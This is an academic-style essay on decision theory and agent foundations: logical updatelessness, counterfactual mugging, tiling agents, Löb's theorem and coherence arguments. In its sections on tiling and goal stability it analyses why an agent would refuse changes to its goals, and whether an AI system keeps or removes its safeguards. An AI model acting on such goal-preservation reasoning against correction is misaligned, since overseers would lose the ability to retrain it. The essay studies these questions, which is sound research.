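The example that first suggested the term is about a hitchhiker whom Ekman has already caught lying. Repeating her promise won't help, since she is still the person who was lying a moment ago. She has to show that she has thought the matter through, seen that someone who plans not to pay will die in the desert, and learned from it. She also has to show that the later stages of her reasoning will agree with this one, so that nothing she thinks of during the drive will change her mind again.

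We can make the order more exact by imagining a program that proves every theorem, starting with those that have the shortest proofs. The logical time of a fact is the point at which the program proves it. This produces a puzzle if a predictor uses stronger axioms than the agent it predicts. The predictor may have a short proof of what the agent will do. The prediction then seems to come before the action by the agent's axioms, so the agent concludes that it can't affect the prediction. Yet agents that act as if they controlled the prediction do better.

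Demski traces the puzzle to two ways one stage of reasoning can be later than another, by using longer proofs or stronger axioms. Logical induction merges the two, because with enough time it learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. Its early predictions can be wrong, so a late agent's actual decision always adds some information.

He offers logical time as an informal aid and asks readers not to take it too seriously. A precise version would need a theory of which logical facts depend on which, and he says time adds nothing formal to such a theory.

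### Two agents that predict each other

To predict something is to try to be later than it in logical time. Two agents that try to predict each other therefore compete to be later, but *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* (2024) shows that both can sometimes succeed. It considers programs that play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. If each program tried to simulate the other, neither would ever finish. Each can instead search for a proof about what the other will do.

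| Program | Rule | What it does against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperate if it can prove the other will cooperate; otherwise defect | Cooperates |
| RaifBot | Defect if it can prove the other will defect; otherwise cooperate | Defects |
| ContrarianBot | Defect if it can prove the other will cooperate; otherwise cooperate | Cooperates, but can't prove that it will |

Two FairBots each cooperate because each has proved that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, guarantees that these proofs exist, even though the reasoning looks circular. Two RaifBots defect for the same reason. ContrarianBot can't find a proof that its copy cooperates, because such a proof would make both of them defect.

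Mutual prediction is therefore possible, but it can lead to a bad outcome as easily as a good one. FairBot also treats a claim it has almost proved the same as one it has no information about. Levine suggests that, while the search for a proof continues, logical induction could provide a degree of confidence that the other player will cooperate.

### Whether every game is a repeated game

Demski also claims that in logical time "all games are iterated games". To predict what will happen in a game, an agent looks at similar games that are simple enough to work out. One of these is the same game between players who have had less time to think. So even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each player has a kind of history to respond to and can use tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move.

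This shows that two players could cooperate in a single game for the reasons that support cooperation in repeated ones, but not that they will. Demski notes that the folk theorem of game theory implies almost any outcome is possible when players meet repeatedly, including nearly constant defection. The players also have to consult the same series of imagined games, and one reader asked when they would have any incentive to do so.

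Imagined rounds also differ from real repetition in that nobody receives their payoffs, so a player loses nothing by defecting in one unless it affects how someone else reasons. Demski reports that agents based on logical induction learn from similar games but consider only the payoff of their current decision. They end up roughly in a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only such pattern is for both to defect.

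### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π

Nesov replaced Omega's coin with a mathematical fact in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). With the same stakes as before, Omega tells the player that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8, and asks for 10 dollars because it is even. If it had been odd, he would have given her 100 dollars, provided she would have paid for an even digit. Before she knew the digit, odd and even would have seemed equally likely, so a policy of paying would have seemed worth 45 dollars, as with the coin, but now she knows that she could never have won.

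Everyday arrangements can have a similar structure. Some friends agree to split every restaurant bill equally because nobody wants to do the sums. If one of them always adds up her own dishes and backs out whenever they come to less than an equal share, the others will stop inviting her. Backing out on evenings when an equal split would cost her more therefore also loses her the benefit on evenings when it would cost her less, even though each sum has only one correct answer.

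*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying Omega. Suppose an AI system has to write a successor that will meet Omega. The system can't calculate the digit yet, but the successor will be able to. The system only has to decide whether the successor pays, which with our stakes amounts to a bet that wins 100 dollars if the digit is odd and loses 10 if it is even. A system that is willing to bet on digits will accept, so it will write a successor that pays even when the answer is as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4. To do this without being bound, the successor has to keep giving weight to possibilities it knows are contradictory.

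The argument shows what the agent wants, at the earlier stage, to do at the later one. It doesn't show that the agent has a reason to comply at the later stage, which was already in dispute for the coin. Paying also seems harder to defend here, because not even a possible counterpart benefits. One reader of the essay replied that the two kinds of ignorance aren't so different. If a safe's combination is the answer to a calculation, someone who hasn't done the calculation doesn't know what the safe contains, and that seems an ordinary thing not to know.

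It is also unclear how Omega could run the game. If the digit is really odd, he has to work out what the player would do if it were even. He can't just simulate her, because she would calculate the digit and find that it is odd. Nesov suggests that Omega replaces the part of her program that calculates whether the digit is odd or even with the false answer, and then runs the rest.

A reader objected that there is no objective fact about what an agent would do if an odd digit were even, just as there is none about what it would do if the number 1 were even. The result depends on how Omega edits the agent's program, and an agent that knew his method could rewrite itself to give whatever answer he rewards. Nesov replied that the digit enters the agent's reasoning at one identifiable place, whereas the oddness of 1 is involved almost everywhere. Omega could avoid the difficulty by telling the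 agent that the digit is even and seeing what it does, but then he would learn only how it responds to what it is told.

Another proposal compares the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, "if it is even, she pays" and "if it is even, she refuses" are both logically true, because their shared condition is false. Omega could accept whichever statement has the shorter proof. This gives a sensible answer only if her policy is easier to establish than the digit. Her policy then comes before the digit in logical time, just as a policy for the coin can exist before the toss.

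### Handing control to a later self

Garrabrant argues in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) that it is much harder for an agent to get its later stages to follow its early judgement about mathematics than its early judgement about coins. In the usual models, an updateless agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only from observation, so it can write out its whole policy in advance.

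An agent that learns mathematics as it goes can't do this, because the list of everything it might work out is too large for its first stage to hold. That stage has to choose a program to do the thinking later. In doing so, it hands control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand, and it needs that agent to keep serving its purposes.

Garrabrant calls this kind of problem robust delegation. In most applications, the weaker agent is a human and the stronger one is an AI system. He thinks an agent's past and future selves can avoid all conflict only if the same centre of control is in charge throughout. That centre has to be simple enough for the earliest stage to follow, and the later stages have to use their greater ability on its behalf.

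### The mugging with evidence

The early stage doesn't have to settle everything itself, since it can decide to let later information guide the agent. Demski and colleagues use another version of the mugging to show when it should. Omega's coin is now biased, and every bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, he shows the player some demonstration tosses of the same coin. If she sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability that the next one lands heads is

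$$h=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

In version A, Omega decides whether to give her the 100 dollars after tails by asking what she would have done after heads, given the demonstration she actually saw. Paying is then worth

$$100(1-h)-10h=100-110h,$$

so she should pay if $h$ is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above.

In version B, if the coin lands tails, Omega gives her 100 dollars with a probability equal to the total probability of the demonstrations after which she would pay, including those she did not see. Paying after a demonstration of probability $p$ therefore raises her chance of the prize by $p$ whenever the coin lands tails, whatever demonstration she sees. Averaged over all the biases, tails has probability 1/2, so this is worth $50p$. The cost is $10hp$, because she hands over the money only if she sees this demonstration and the coin lands heads. The net gain is $p(50-10h)$, and $50-10h$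 is always at least 40, so she should pay whatever she sees.

For 18 demonstration tosses, the gains in dollars are:

| What she sees | Probability of heads | Gain from paying, version A | Gain from paying, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 tails | 0.05 | 94.50 | 49.50 |
| 9 heads, 9 tails | 0.5 | 45 | 45 |
| 18 heads | 0.95 | −4.50 | 40.50 |

The player has the same beliefs about the coin in both versions, but Omega's prediction takes her evidence into account only in version A. She should therefore let the evidence change her decision in version A and ignore it in version B.

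Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way. It would act on their results unless it had a good reason not to, such as facing a predictor that ignored them. This would reduce the harm done by bad early beliefs.

### Why early beliefs are a poor basis for commitment

The problem with this plan is that an updateless agent uses its early beliefs to decide which later results to act on. A prior of one half is sensible for a fair coin, but a logical inductor's first prices needn't be sensible. Suppose its first price for "the digit is even" is 95 cents. By the formula for version A, the agent would want to commit to refusing Omega, while at 50 cents it would want to commit to paying. The definition of a logical inductor permits either price, so the commitment is close to arbitrary.

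It is also unclear what the agent's policy should respond to. An ordinary policy gives an action for each observation, but someone who thinks about π changes her beliefs without observing anything. A list of the propositions she knows isn't a sufficient input either, because what she can do with them depends on which inferences she has made. Demski and colleagues therefore treat her complete set of beliefs as the observation, so a policy gives an action for each possible state of belief.

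The beliefs are then too large for the agent to reason about. At any time, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those sentences, so the inductor hasn't assigned it a probability. But an updateless agent needs to know how likely each observation is to compare policies.

Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification, Bayesian logical induction, that gives probabilities to these long sentences. If $Q$ is a possible list of prices for a later day $m$, the agent's beliefs on day $n$ must satisfy

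$$P_n(\varphi\mid\text{the prices on day } m \text{ are } Q)=Q(\varphi).$$

This resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle, because the agent defers to the prices it expects to have later. When day $m$ comes, it learns the prices and changes its mind by ordinary conditionalisation. Its present price for a claim must also equal the average of the prices it expects for the next day.

The agent can meet these conditions by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then give probability zero to ever changing its mind, even though it keeps changing it. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying and look for further conditions to exclude it. In an earlier attempt, Demski and the researcher Martín Soto defined a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues say it isn't very good.

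### The trade-off between learning and commitment

Soto came to think the difficulty is fundamental. If an agent works out a digit of π and lets its actions depend on the digit, it can use the digit wherever that helps, but it can no longer cooperate with the counterpart it would have had if the digit had been different. The agent faces the same choice with every other fact it might work out.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn something and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the earlier self still has to decide, while knowing very little, which facts should affect which actions. The agent can't learn everything first and then pick which facts to use, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned.

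He thinks the game of chicken is a more realistic example than Omega. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, will avoid a crash. But if the other driver knows this about her, he will go straight and win. She would have done better to commit to going straight before she knew anything about him. Even thinking about what he is likely to do can weaken her position, so she has a reason to commit before thinking.

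Suppose going straight is worth 10 if the other driver swerves and −90 if they crash, and swerving is worth 0. A driver who initially thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that the other will swerve, whatever she does, prefers to commit to going straight. If both drivers start with that opinion, they both commit and crash. Each has acted on her earliest judgement, which a little more thought about the other driver might have changed.

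One reader proposed a compromise in which an agent acts on everything it calculates but stays updateless about what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would refuse Omega when the game depends on a digit of π, but the reader accepted that loss because such games seem rare. Soto replied that other agents might not adopt the same rule and could exploit those that did. He also doubts there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. The compromise still seems attractive for an agent that starts out ignorant of mathematics, because it has more to lose from its own early errors than from a rare game with Omega.

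### When consistency gets in the way of learning

Cole Wyeth makes a broader case against updatelessness in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). He argues that a prior that doesn't reflect anything about the world is just a set of mistaken beliefs. These mistakes do little harm to ordinary Bayesians, because people with reasonable priors tend to agree once they have enough evidence. An updateless agent keeps judging its policy by the prior, so the mistakes can last. If it is updateless about logic as well, it may follow a bad strategy forever "simply because it at one point was wrong about math".

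Wyeth also asks how far back an agent's commitments should go. If they go back to before it existed, it has to choose them knowing almost nothing about the universe. If they go back only to its creation, it could have made them then. Wyeth explains that it doesn't because it can't think of every useful commitment in its first moment. On his reading, UDT is therefore partly a response to limited computing power, which makes the quality of early reasoning more important.

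A defender can answer that an updateless agent can still correct its mistakes. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge will hold twenty tonnes, then checks her work and gets two. If she starts out believing that checks usually catch errors, her initial policy will be to close the bridge if a check gives a lower figure. Wyeth's objection applies when an agent's early beliefs about what its later calculations will show are wrong, and logical induction permits such beliefs.

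Wyeth proposes that the agent choose its policies using evidential decision theory and everything it knows at the time. It would still commit to paying Omega if it expected to meet him, but it wouldn't be bound by commitments it might have made when it knew less. Wyeth admits that the proposal has a similar weakness. An agent that can rewrite itself might do so as soon as it exists, when it is still ignorant, and a series of such changes could leave it with a policy that nobody understands. He hopes the agent would have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should change itself, so that its first commitments would come later in logical time.

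### Letting the prior change

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author propose one way to keep some of the benefits of updatelessness while allowing the prior to change. Sometimes an agent thinks of a possibility it had never considered, so its prior gave that possibility no probability. A closed-minded agent keeps its old plan, while an open-minded one constructs a new prior that includes the possibility and follows the policy it now thinks it should have committed to at the outset. This isn't conditionalisation, because the old prior didn't include the new possibility.

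Demski supports this approach in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), which begins with a player who pays Omega after losing the toss. A week later Omega returns and asks her to pay again for the same toss. Her prior still gives heads and tails equal probability, so she pays again. If he came every week for a year, she would pay him 520 dollars for a single toss. Paying could still be right, since her policy would have earned far more after tails. But if her prior were mistaken about the coin, she would repeat the mistake every week and never correct it.

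His *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives a definite rule, which divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent falls back on the policy of an ordinary agent that updates on what it learns. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. This is the Nash bargaining solution, similar to the product that Garrabrant used for the couple with a chance of moving to California. The rule excludes commitments that would leave any hypothesis worse off than the fallback, so one part of the prior can't impose large losses on another.

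Whether the player pays depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If a single hypothesis describes Omega's coin as fair, a policy of paying gains 45 dollars in expectation under that hypothesis, so she pays. If the coin lands heads under one hypothesis and tails under another, paying loses 10 dollars under the first, so she refuses. With the digit of π, she pays if she treats the digits as random in her early beliefs, and refuses if those beliefs contain one hypothesis on which this digit is even and another on which it is odd.

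## When an agent would leave its own decision rule unchanged

Wyeth worries about agents that rewrite themselves too early. Other agents would not want to rewrite themselves, and Demski and colleagues use this idea to define a kind of agreement between agent-moments. One agent-moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. A property of an agent tiles if earlier agent-moments with the property trust the later ones, so that the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

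By this test, the commuter trusts herself, because on a dry morning she has no reason to change what she would do on a wet one. The woman who would pay a friend 2 dollars to stop her later self from choosing doesn't trust that self, and the young nobleman who signs away his land doesn't trust his later self either.

Demski and colleagues study tiling mainly for the sake of AI safety. A system with safeguards against harming people stays safe only if it has no motive to remove them. But a safeguard is unlikely to tile by itself. If we expect it to last because the system reasons in a certain way, then that way of reasoning has to last too. So the question is usually whether an agent would keep its whole way of making decisions, including its goal.

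### Why an agent would keep its goal

Suppose someone offers the young nobleman a pill that would turn him into a conservative. He judges the offer by the values he has now. If he takes the pill, he will keep the estate, which by those values is a bad result, so he refuses. In general, let $u$ be an agent's present utility function and $\pi_u$ the policy that is best for it. If the agent adopted another utility function $v$, it would follow a policy $\pi_v$ that is best for $v$. Since no policy does better than $\pi_u$ by the standard of $u$,

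$$\mathbb E(u\mid \pi_u)\;\geq\;\mathbb E(u\mid \pi_v).$$

Ngo adds in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that the argument gets stronger as the agent gets more powerful. If an agent has no power to pursue its goal, changing the goal makes no difference. But if it can shape the world perfectly, no change of goal could improve the result as judged by its current goal, and many would make it worse.

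This argument is about what serves the agent's goal. As Ngo points out, no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function. He also lists ways people's goals can change. Brain damage can change them against a person's will. Blackmail can make changing them worthwhile. If the police will burn the villages unless the nobleman gives up his socialism, he may serve the peasants best by giving it up. The inequality above doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that an agent's goal affects the world only through what the agent does. In another case, which Ngo takes from Soares, someone who wants to become a rock star might have a better chance if she stopped caring about fame and came to love the music. Ngo thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI system is unlikely to face these problems, so he expects its goals to be fairly stable.

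Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. But they argue that rationality about means only requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so there is no time at which the agent is failing to pursue one of its own goals.

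This seems right about a goal that fades. It is less convincing about the pill, because the nobleman is still a socialist when he decides whether to take it, and taking it is a bad way to help the peasants. An agent that ranks all its acts by its present goal will refuse the pill, whatever we would say about it afterwards.

### A rule that recommends its own replacement

An agent can be determined to keep its goal and still want to change how it makes decisions, as Newcomb's problem shows. Suppose a person is presented with two boxes and can't see into the first. A predictor has forecast what the person will choose, and its forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the person makes.

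A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. The predictor has already filled them, so taking the second box gets her another thousand dollars and can't affect the million. But suppose she learns on Monday that the predictor will examine her on Tuesday and offer her the boxes on Wednesday. If she can rewrite her decision rule on Monday, the new rule will affect what the predictor finds.

| Rule on Tuesday | Expected winnings on Wednesday |
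|---|---|
| Take both boxes | 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 |
| Take only the first box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 |

Causal decision theory itself implies that she should pay up to 979,000 dollars on Monday to become someone who takes one box. Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory that recommends switching to another as inconsistent in a sense, though they call avoiding such inconsistency a rather strict condition of rationality.

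The rule she would switch to is peculiar because it would depend on when she happened to think of rewriting herself. She would take one box if the predictor examined her after the rewriting, and both if he examined her before it. If she rewrites herself on Monday, nothing she does then can affect a prediction made on Sunday, so she has no reason to give up the extra thousand dollars in that case.

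Evidential decision theorists have no reason to rewrite themselves here, but they do when both boxes are transparent, because they would then take both and would pay beforehand to prevent it. Demski and colleagues add that agents of either kind might want to commit themselves to retaliating against an attack, as in mutually assured destruction. An updateless agent seems not to need such commitments. Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for updateless decision theory, so they set out to prove this.

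### Agents that act only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began the study of tiling in 2013 with agents that act only on proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an early design of this kind. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it finds a proof that justifies the change.

A robot that looks after a dam might open a sluice only if it has proved from its axioms that doing so is safe. Today it has to decide whether to lock the gates or leave its later self in charge tomorrow, when it will follow the same rule with new measurements. It can prove that its later self will open a sluice only after proving that this is safe. To conclude that opening the sluice will be safe, it also needs the principle that whenever its axioms prove a claim of this kind, the claim is true. It can't check the later proof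 because that proof doesn't exist yet.

Löb's theorem, which helped the two FairBots to cooperate, gets in the way here. According to the theorem, if a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true", it can already prove X. Let X be the claim that opening every sluice during a flood is safe, and suppose the robot can prove that X is true if its axioms prove it. It can then reason as follows:

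1. Let L be the sentence "if my axioms prove L, then X is true". Logicians have a standard way of constructing sentences that refer to themselves like this.
2. Suppose my axioms prove L. Anyone can check a proof mechanically, so my axioms also prove that they prove L. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of X.
3. If my axioms prove X, then X is true, by the principle I am relying on.
4. So if my axioms prove L, X is true. But this is exactly what L claims, so I have now proved L.
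5. Since my axioms prove L, X is true.

The argument works for any claim, so a robot that trusted all its own proofs would open every sluice during a flood. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once they allow sentences of this kind, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

The robot could approve a single act by checking the proof for it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder because the robot has to approve every judgement its later self might make, though it can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. It can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each version would have to be weaker than the one before. However, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series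 of agents in which each can justify starting the next and their power to prove things never falls below a set level.

One reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested that the robot check only that its successor acts on proofs from the same axioms and builds only successors that do so too. This avoids the theorem because the robot no longer tries to show that its successor's acts are safe, but the robot wanted to know whether they were safe. As the reader recognised, this approach also prevents the robots from ever improving their logic.

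### Why probability avoids the obstacle

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason by probability. The corresponding theorem would be that if an agent can prove "if I give X a probability of at least 0.9, then X is true", it can prove X. Let X be the claim that 1 = 2. The agent can prove that this is false, and it knows that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to one, so it can prove that it gives the claim a probability below 0.9. It can therefore prove the quoted sentence, because the "if" part is false, but it doesn't follow that 1 = 2. An agent that relies on proof can't reason this way because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove that it will never prove 1 = 2 if its axioms are consistent.

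The argument about L fails at the second step. An agent that gives L a probability of 0.9 can be almost sure only that it gives L a probability of slightly less than 0.9. The difference can be as small as we like but never zero, and it stops the fourth step from leading back to L. A robot that opens sluices when they are very probably safe can therefore think its later self's judgements are very probably right without having to accept anything absurd. Armstrong removed an obstacle but didn't prove that any agent of this kind would leave itself unchanged.

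### Trusting choices one cannot predict

A proof that an agent trusts its later self would be of little use if the agent had to know what that self would do. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who couldn't predict its moves against Kasparov. They knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win and be effective at it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a requirement for tiling results, which they called the Vingean principle. An agent must be able to trust its later self by reasoning about how that self decides, without predicting its exact choices.

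People do this whenever they plan in outline and leave the details for later. This is hard to represent in ordinary decision theory, which leaves an agent nothing to work out later. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reports that results at the time covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above some threshold. The dam robot is such an agent, because it will open any sluice it can prove safe and doesn't look for the best one.

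### Updateless agents with a soldering iron

Demski and colleagues consider agents that look for the best option. In their model, some actions force the agent to respond in a particular way to other observations. For example, a robot might use a soldering iron to rewire itself so that it will press a green button later. Each of these actions has a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside. We can therefore replace any policy that involves self-modification with one that doesn't, called the effective policy. In the example, the robot's effective policy is to pretend to solder and to press the green button later.

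The first assumption is Policy Fairness, which means that two policies are equally good if they have the same effective policy. Without some assumption like this, no agent could be sure to tile, since the world might punish agents that don't modify themselves.

UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that picks a whole policy at once, needs no further assumptions. By Policy Fairness, any policy that involves self-modification has an effective policy that is just as good and involves none, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

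Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in a single calculation, so no agent-moment has to trust another. It also isn't feasible to build a powerful agent that settles everything in advance.

UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it chooses each action separately, but it doesn't always tile. In the game with red and green buttons, an agent that expects itself to press red both times would do better to press green and rewire itself to press green again. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with a second assumption, Policy Coordination. This requires that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy, considered separately, must look at least as good as what the agent actually does. The button game violates this because pressing green twice is better overall, but a single green press looks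 worse to an agent that expects its other press to be red.

To prove this, suppose that the agent strictly prefers to solder after some observation. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is just as good as the policy itself. The effective version prescribes only pretending to solder here, so Policy Coordination implies that pretending must look at least as good as soldering. This contradicts the strict preference.

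Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied here too, because the agent's trust follows directly from what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. They want the agent to reach that belief by thinking about how it decides.

### Trust from knowledge of the rule

Their last theorem also concerns UDT 1.0, but it replaces both assumptions with five more detailed ones. Suppose a delivery robot could solder itself in the morning so that it will take the coast road in the evening. The assumptions are:

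- Limited Self-Modification: soldering changes the robot's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force it to solder again.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and being going to take the coast road anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: if the robot supposes that its evening choice will be the one that belongs to the best combination of morning and evening actions, it expects to do at least as well as with any particular combination it could name.
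- Action Coordination: the robot is certain that the road that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the robot is certain that it will take whichever road looks best, though it may not know which road that is.

The proof compares soldering with the best ordinary action the robot could take in the morning. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and taking the coast road, which can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and an evening road. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects at least as much from its best ordinary morning action if it supposes that it will later take the road in the best combination. By Action Coordination, that is also the road that will look best. And the robot already knows that it will take the road that looks best, so the supposition adds nothing. In symbols,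 if $a_m$ is any self-modifying action available after observation $o$, and $A_{-m}$ is the set of ordinary actions,

$$\mathbb E_p\big(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a_m\big)\;\leq\;\max_{a\in A_{-m}}\mathbb E_p\big(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big).$$

This is much closer to the Vingean principle. In the morning the robot only has to know how it will choose a road, not which one it will take.

The robot does, however, have to know how good its choice will be. Suppose it values an evening on the coast road at 7 and one on the hill road at 5, but isn't sure it will calculate correctly later, so it expects only 6 from taking whichever road it then judges best. It would rather hard-wire itself now to take the coast road. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this by requiring the robot to expect at least 7 from that later choice. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be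 before you know what it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

The assumption also excludes people with good reason to distrust themselves. Someone who knows she makes mistakes when tired may be wise to decide on her route in the morning and leave herself no choice later. The theorem applies only to agents without such doubts, so it still assumes much of the trust it is meant to explain.

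*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a draft that builds on the theorem, allows the agent to underestimate its later choice by up to some amount $\varepsilon$. The proof uses the assumption only once, so soldering can then be better than the best ordinary action by at most $\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 1, which is what the robot thinks it would gain by soldering. The draft also shows that, for a suitable learning agent and under further conditions, the average error shrinks towards zero over time. But a small long-run average doesn't protect a robot that can permanently rewire itself on its third day, when its errors may still be large.

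Demski and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent has to assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, and that the known way of doing this without contradiction takes too much computation to be practical. They acknowledge, too, that the limits on self-modification are severe. They expect to relax these limits but not to remove them entirely, because at any point an agent has seen only some of the consequences of a permanent change, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was a good one.

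### Bad rules that approve of themselves

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes also passes this test, since it never prefers to modify itself. An agent with no way to modify itself passes too, because trust depends on which modifications are available.

An agent with real preferences can leave its own decision rule unchanged and still behave very badly. The theorem for UDT 1.1 places no conditions on the prior or the utility function, so it covers an agent whose utility function rewards only random twitching, and one that pays Omega every week because its prior is wrong about the coin. Each of these agents is already following the best policy by its own beliefs.

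An agent can fail because it trusts its later self. According to *A simple model of the Loebstacle*, strong ways around the problem Löb's theorem creates make an agent inconsistent, while weaker ones can make it procrastinate indefinitely. Suppose a man wants to post a letter at some point, but would slightly prefer not to do it today. He trusts tomorrow's self to post it, so he leaves it, and each day he reasons the same way. He never posts the letter, although none of his agent-moments wants to modify another.

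An agent can also fail while trusting itself and keeping its goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* includes a result in which a system never modifies its goals but does worse and worse by its true objective because it relies on a proxy. Self-endorsement therefore shows that agent-moments agree, but we still have to specify a goal in advance and check that their choices serve it.

### When wanting to change is no fault

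An agent can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to how it makes decisions. Suppose someone gives a prize to every agent written in the programming language Python. An agent written in C++ that wants money would translate itself into Python, but it would make all the same decisions afterwards, so its wish to modify itself doesn't reveal any disagreement with how its later self would decide. Demski and colleagues call a problem unfair if success in it depends on something other than how rationally the agent behaves. By their standard, it is fair to punish agents for walking east, because they can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish them for the chips they run on.

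Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor cares only about which boxes people take. A causal decision theorist might object that he really rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally, and that by rewriting her decision rule on Monday she is only accepting a generous bribe. Even if she is right, her agent-moments disagree. On Monday she wants her later self to leave the second box alone, but on Wednesday, if she hasn't rewritten her rule, that self takes it, even though both want only money. The disagreement would not have come to light if nobody had tried to predict her, and a causal decision theorist who faces only ordinary choices, such as whether to take a bicycle or a bus, has no reason to rewrite her rule.

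The nobleman under threat from the police is more like the agent written in C++. He expects to make worse decisions about the estate as a conservative, but accepts this to save the villages.

The would-be rock star could belong in either group. If audiences can tell who really loves music and won't listen to anyone else, they are punishing her for how she thinks, and her decision to change is a sensible response to them. But perhaps she would succeed if she practised six hours a day, and she knows she won't do this for fame. In that case she wants a new goal because she can't rely on her later selves to do what the old one requires.

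## Whether capable systems become more coherent

The would-be rock star wants to change herself because she can't rely on her later selves. Any agent whose choices undermine each other may have a similar reason to change itself, and the people who build or train it may have a similar reason to change it. Yudkowsky argues that enough pressure of this kind will make an AI system look coherent to humans, whatever it was like at first.

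### Yudkowsky's argument

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* sets out the argument. Optimisation here means any process that improves a system by some standard, such as training, natural selection or the system's own attempts to change itself.

The premise of the argument is that an agent that violates coherence will somewhere waste something it values. The examples are the traveller who pays for taxis around three cities and the person with Allais preferences who pays to switch gambles and then pays again to switch back.

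The next premise is that strong and general optimisation removes behaviour that is clearly worse than an available alternative. This can happen without anyone knowing any theorems, because a programmer may notice the taxi bills, training may reinforce staying put, or the system may notice the waste and correct itself.

Even a capable system won't be perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computing power. Suppose it gives a theorem a probability of 0.4. When asked about the theorem together with a lemma that would help to prove it, the system thinks about the lemma and says 0.6. This is incoherent, because two claims can't be more probable together than one of them is alone. Arbital therefore claims only that humans won't be able to predict any large violation of coherence in advance. If we can work out with little computation that the system is going to waste money, so can the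 system, and it can then avoid doing so. The last step in the argument is that if we can't predict any particular violation, we should reason about the system as if it were coherent.

Arbital lists several ways the argument could fail. Engineers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers, and prevent it from modifying itself. Their training might always overlook a certain kind of incoherence. There might be a better standard than expected utility that nobody has thought of. Or some incoherence might never put the system at a disadvantage, so nothing would remove it. Yudkowsky gave a 75 per cent probability that an AI system powerful enough to affect human survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation.

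The exception for harmless incoherence is broad. The woman with two job offers violates completeness and Machina's mother violates independence, yet neither has to take a sure loss, so optimisation that removes only losses could leave both violations in place. Cyclic preferences support Yudkowsky's argument better, but even they cause no loss until someone offers the right trades, so the pressure to remove them depends on what the system encounters.

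### Grace's weaker claim

Grace accepts that an observer can fit a utility function to any behaviour, but points out that whether the agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce the behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both couples behave the same way, but only the second has a conflict to resolve, and once they resolve it they will probably drive off.

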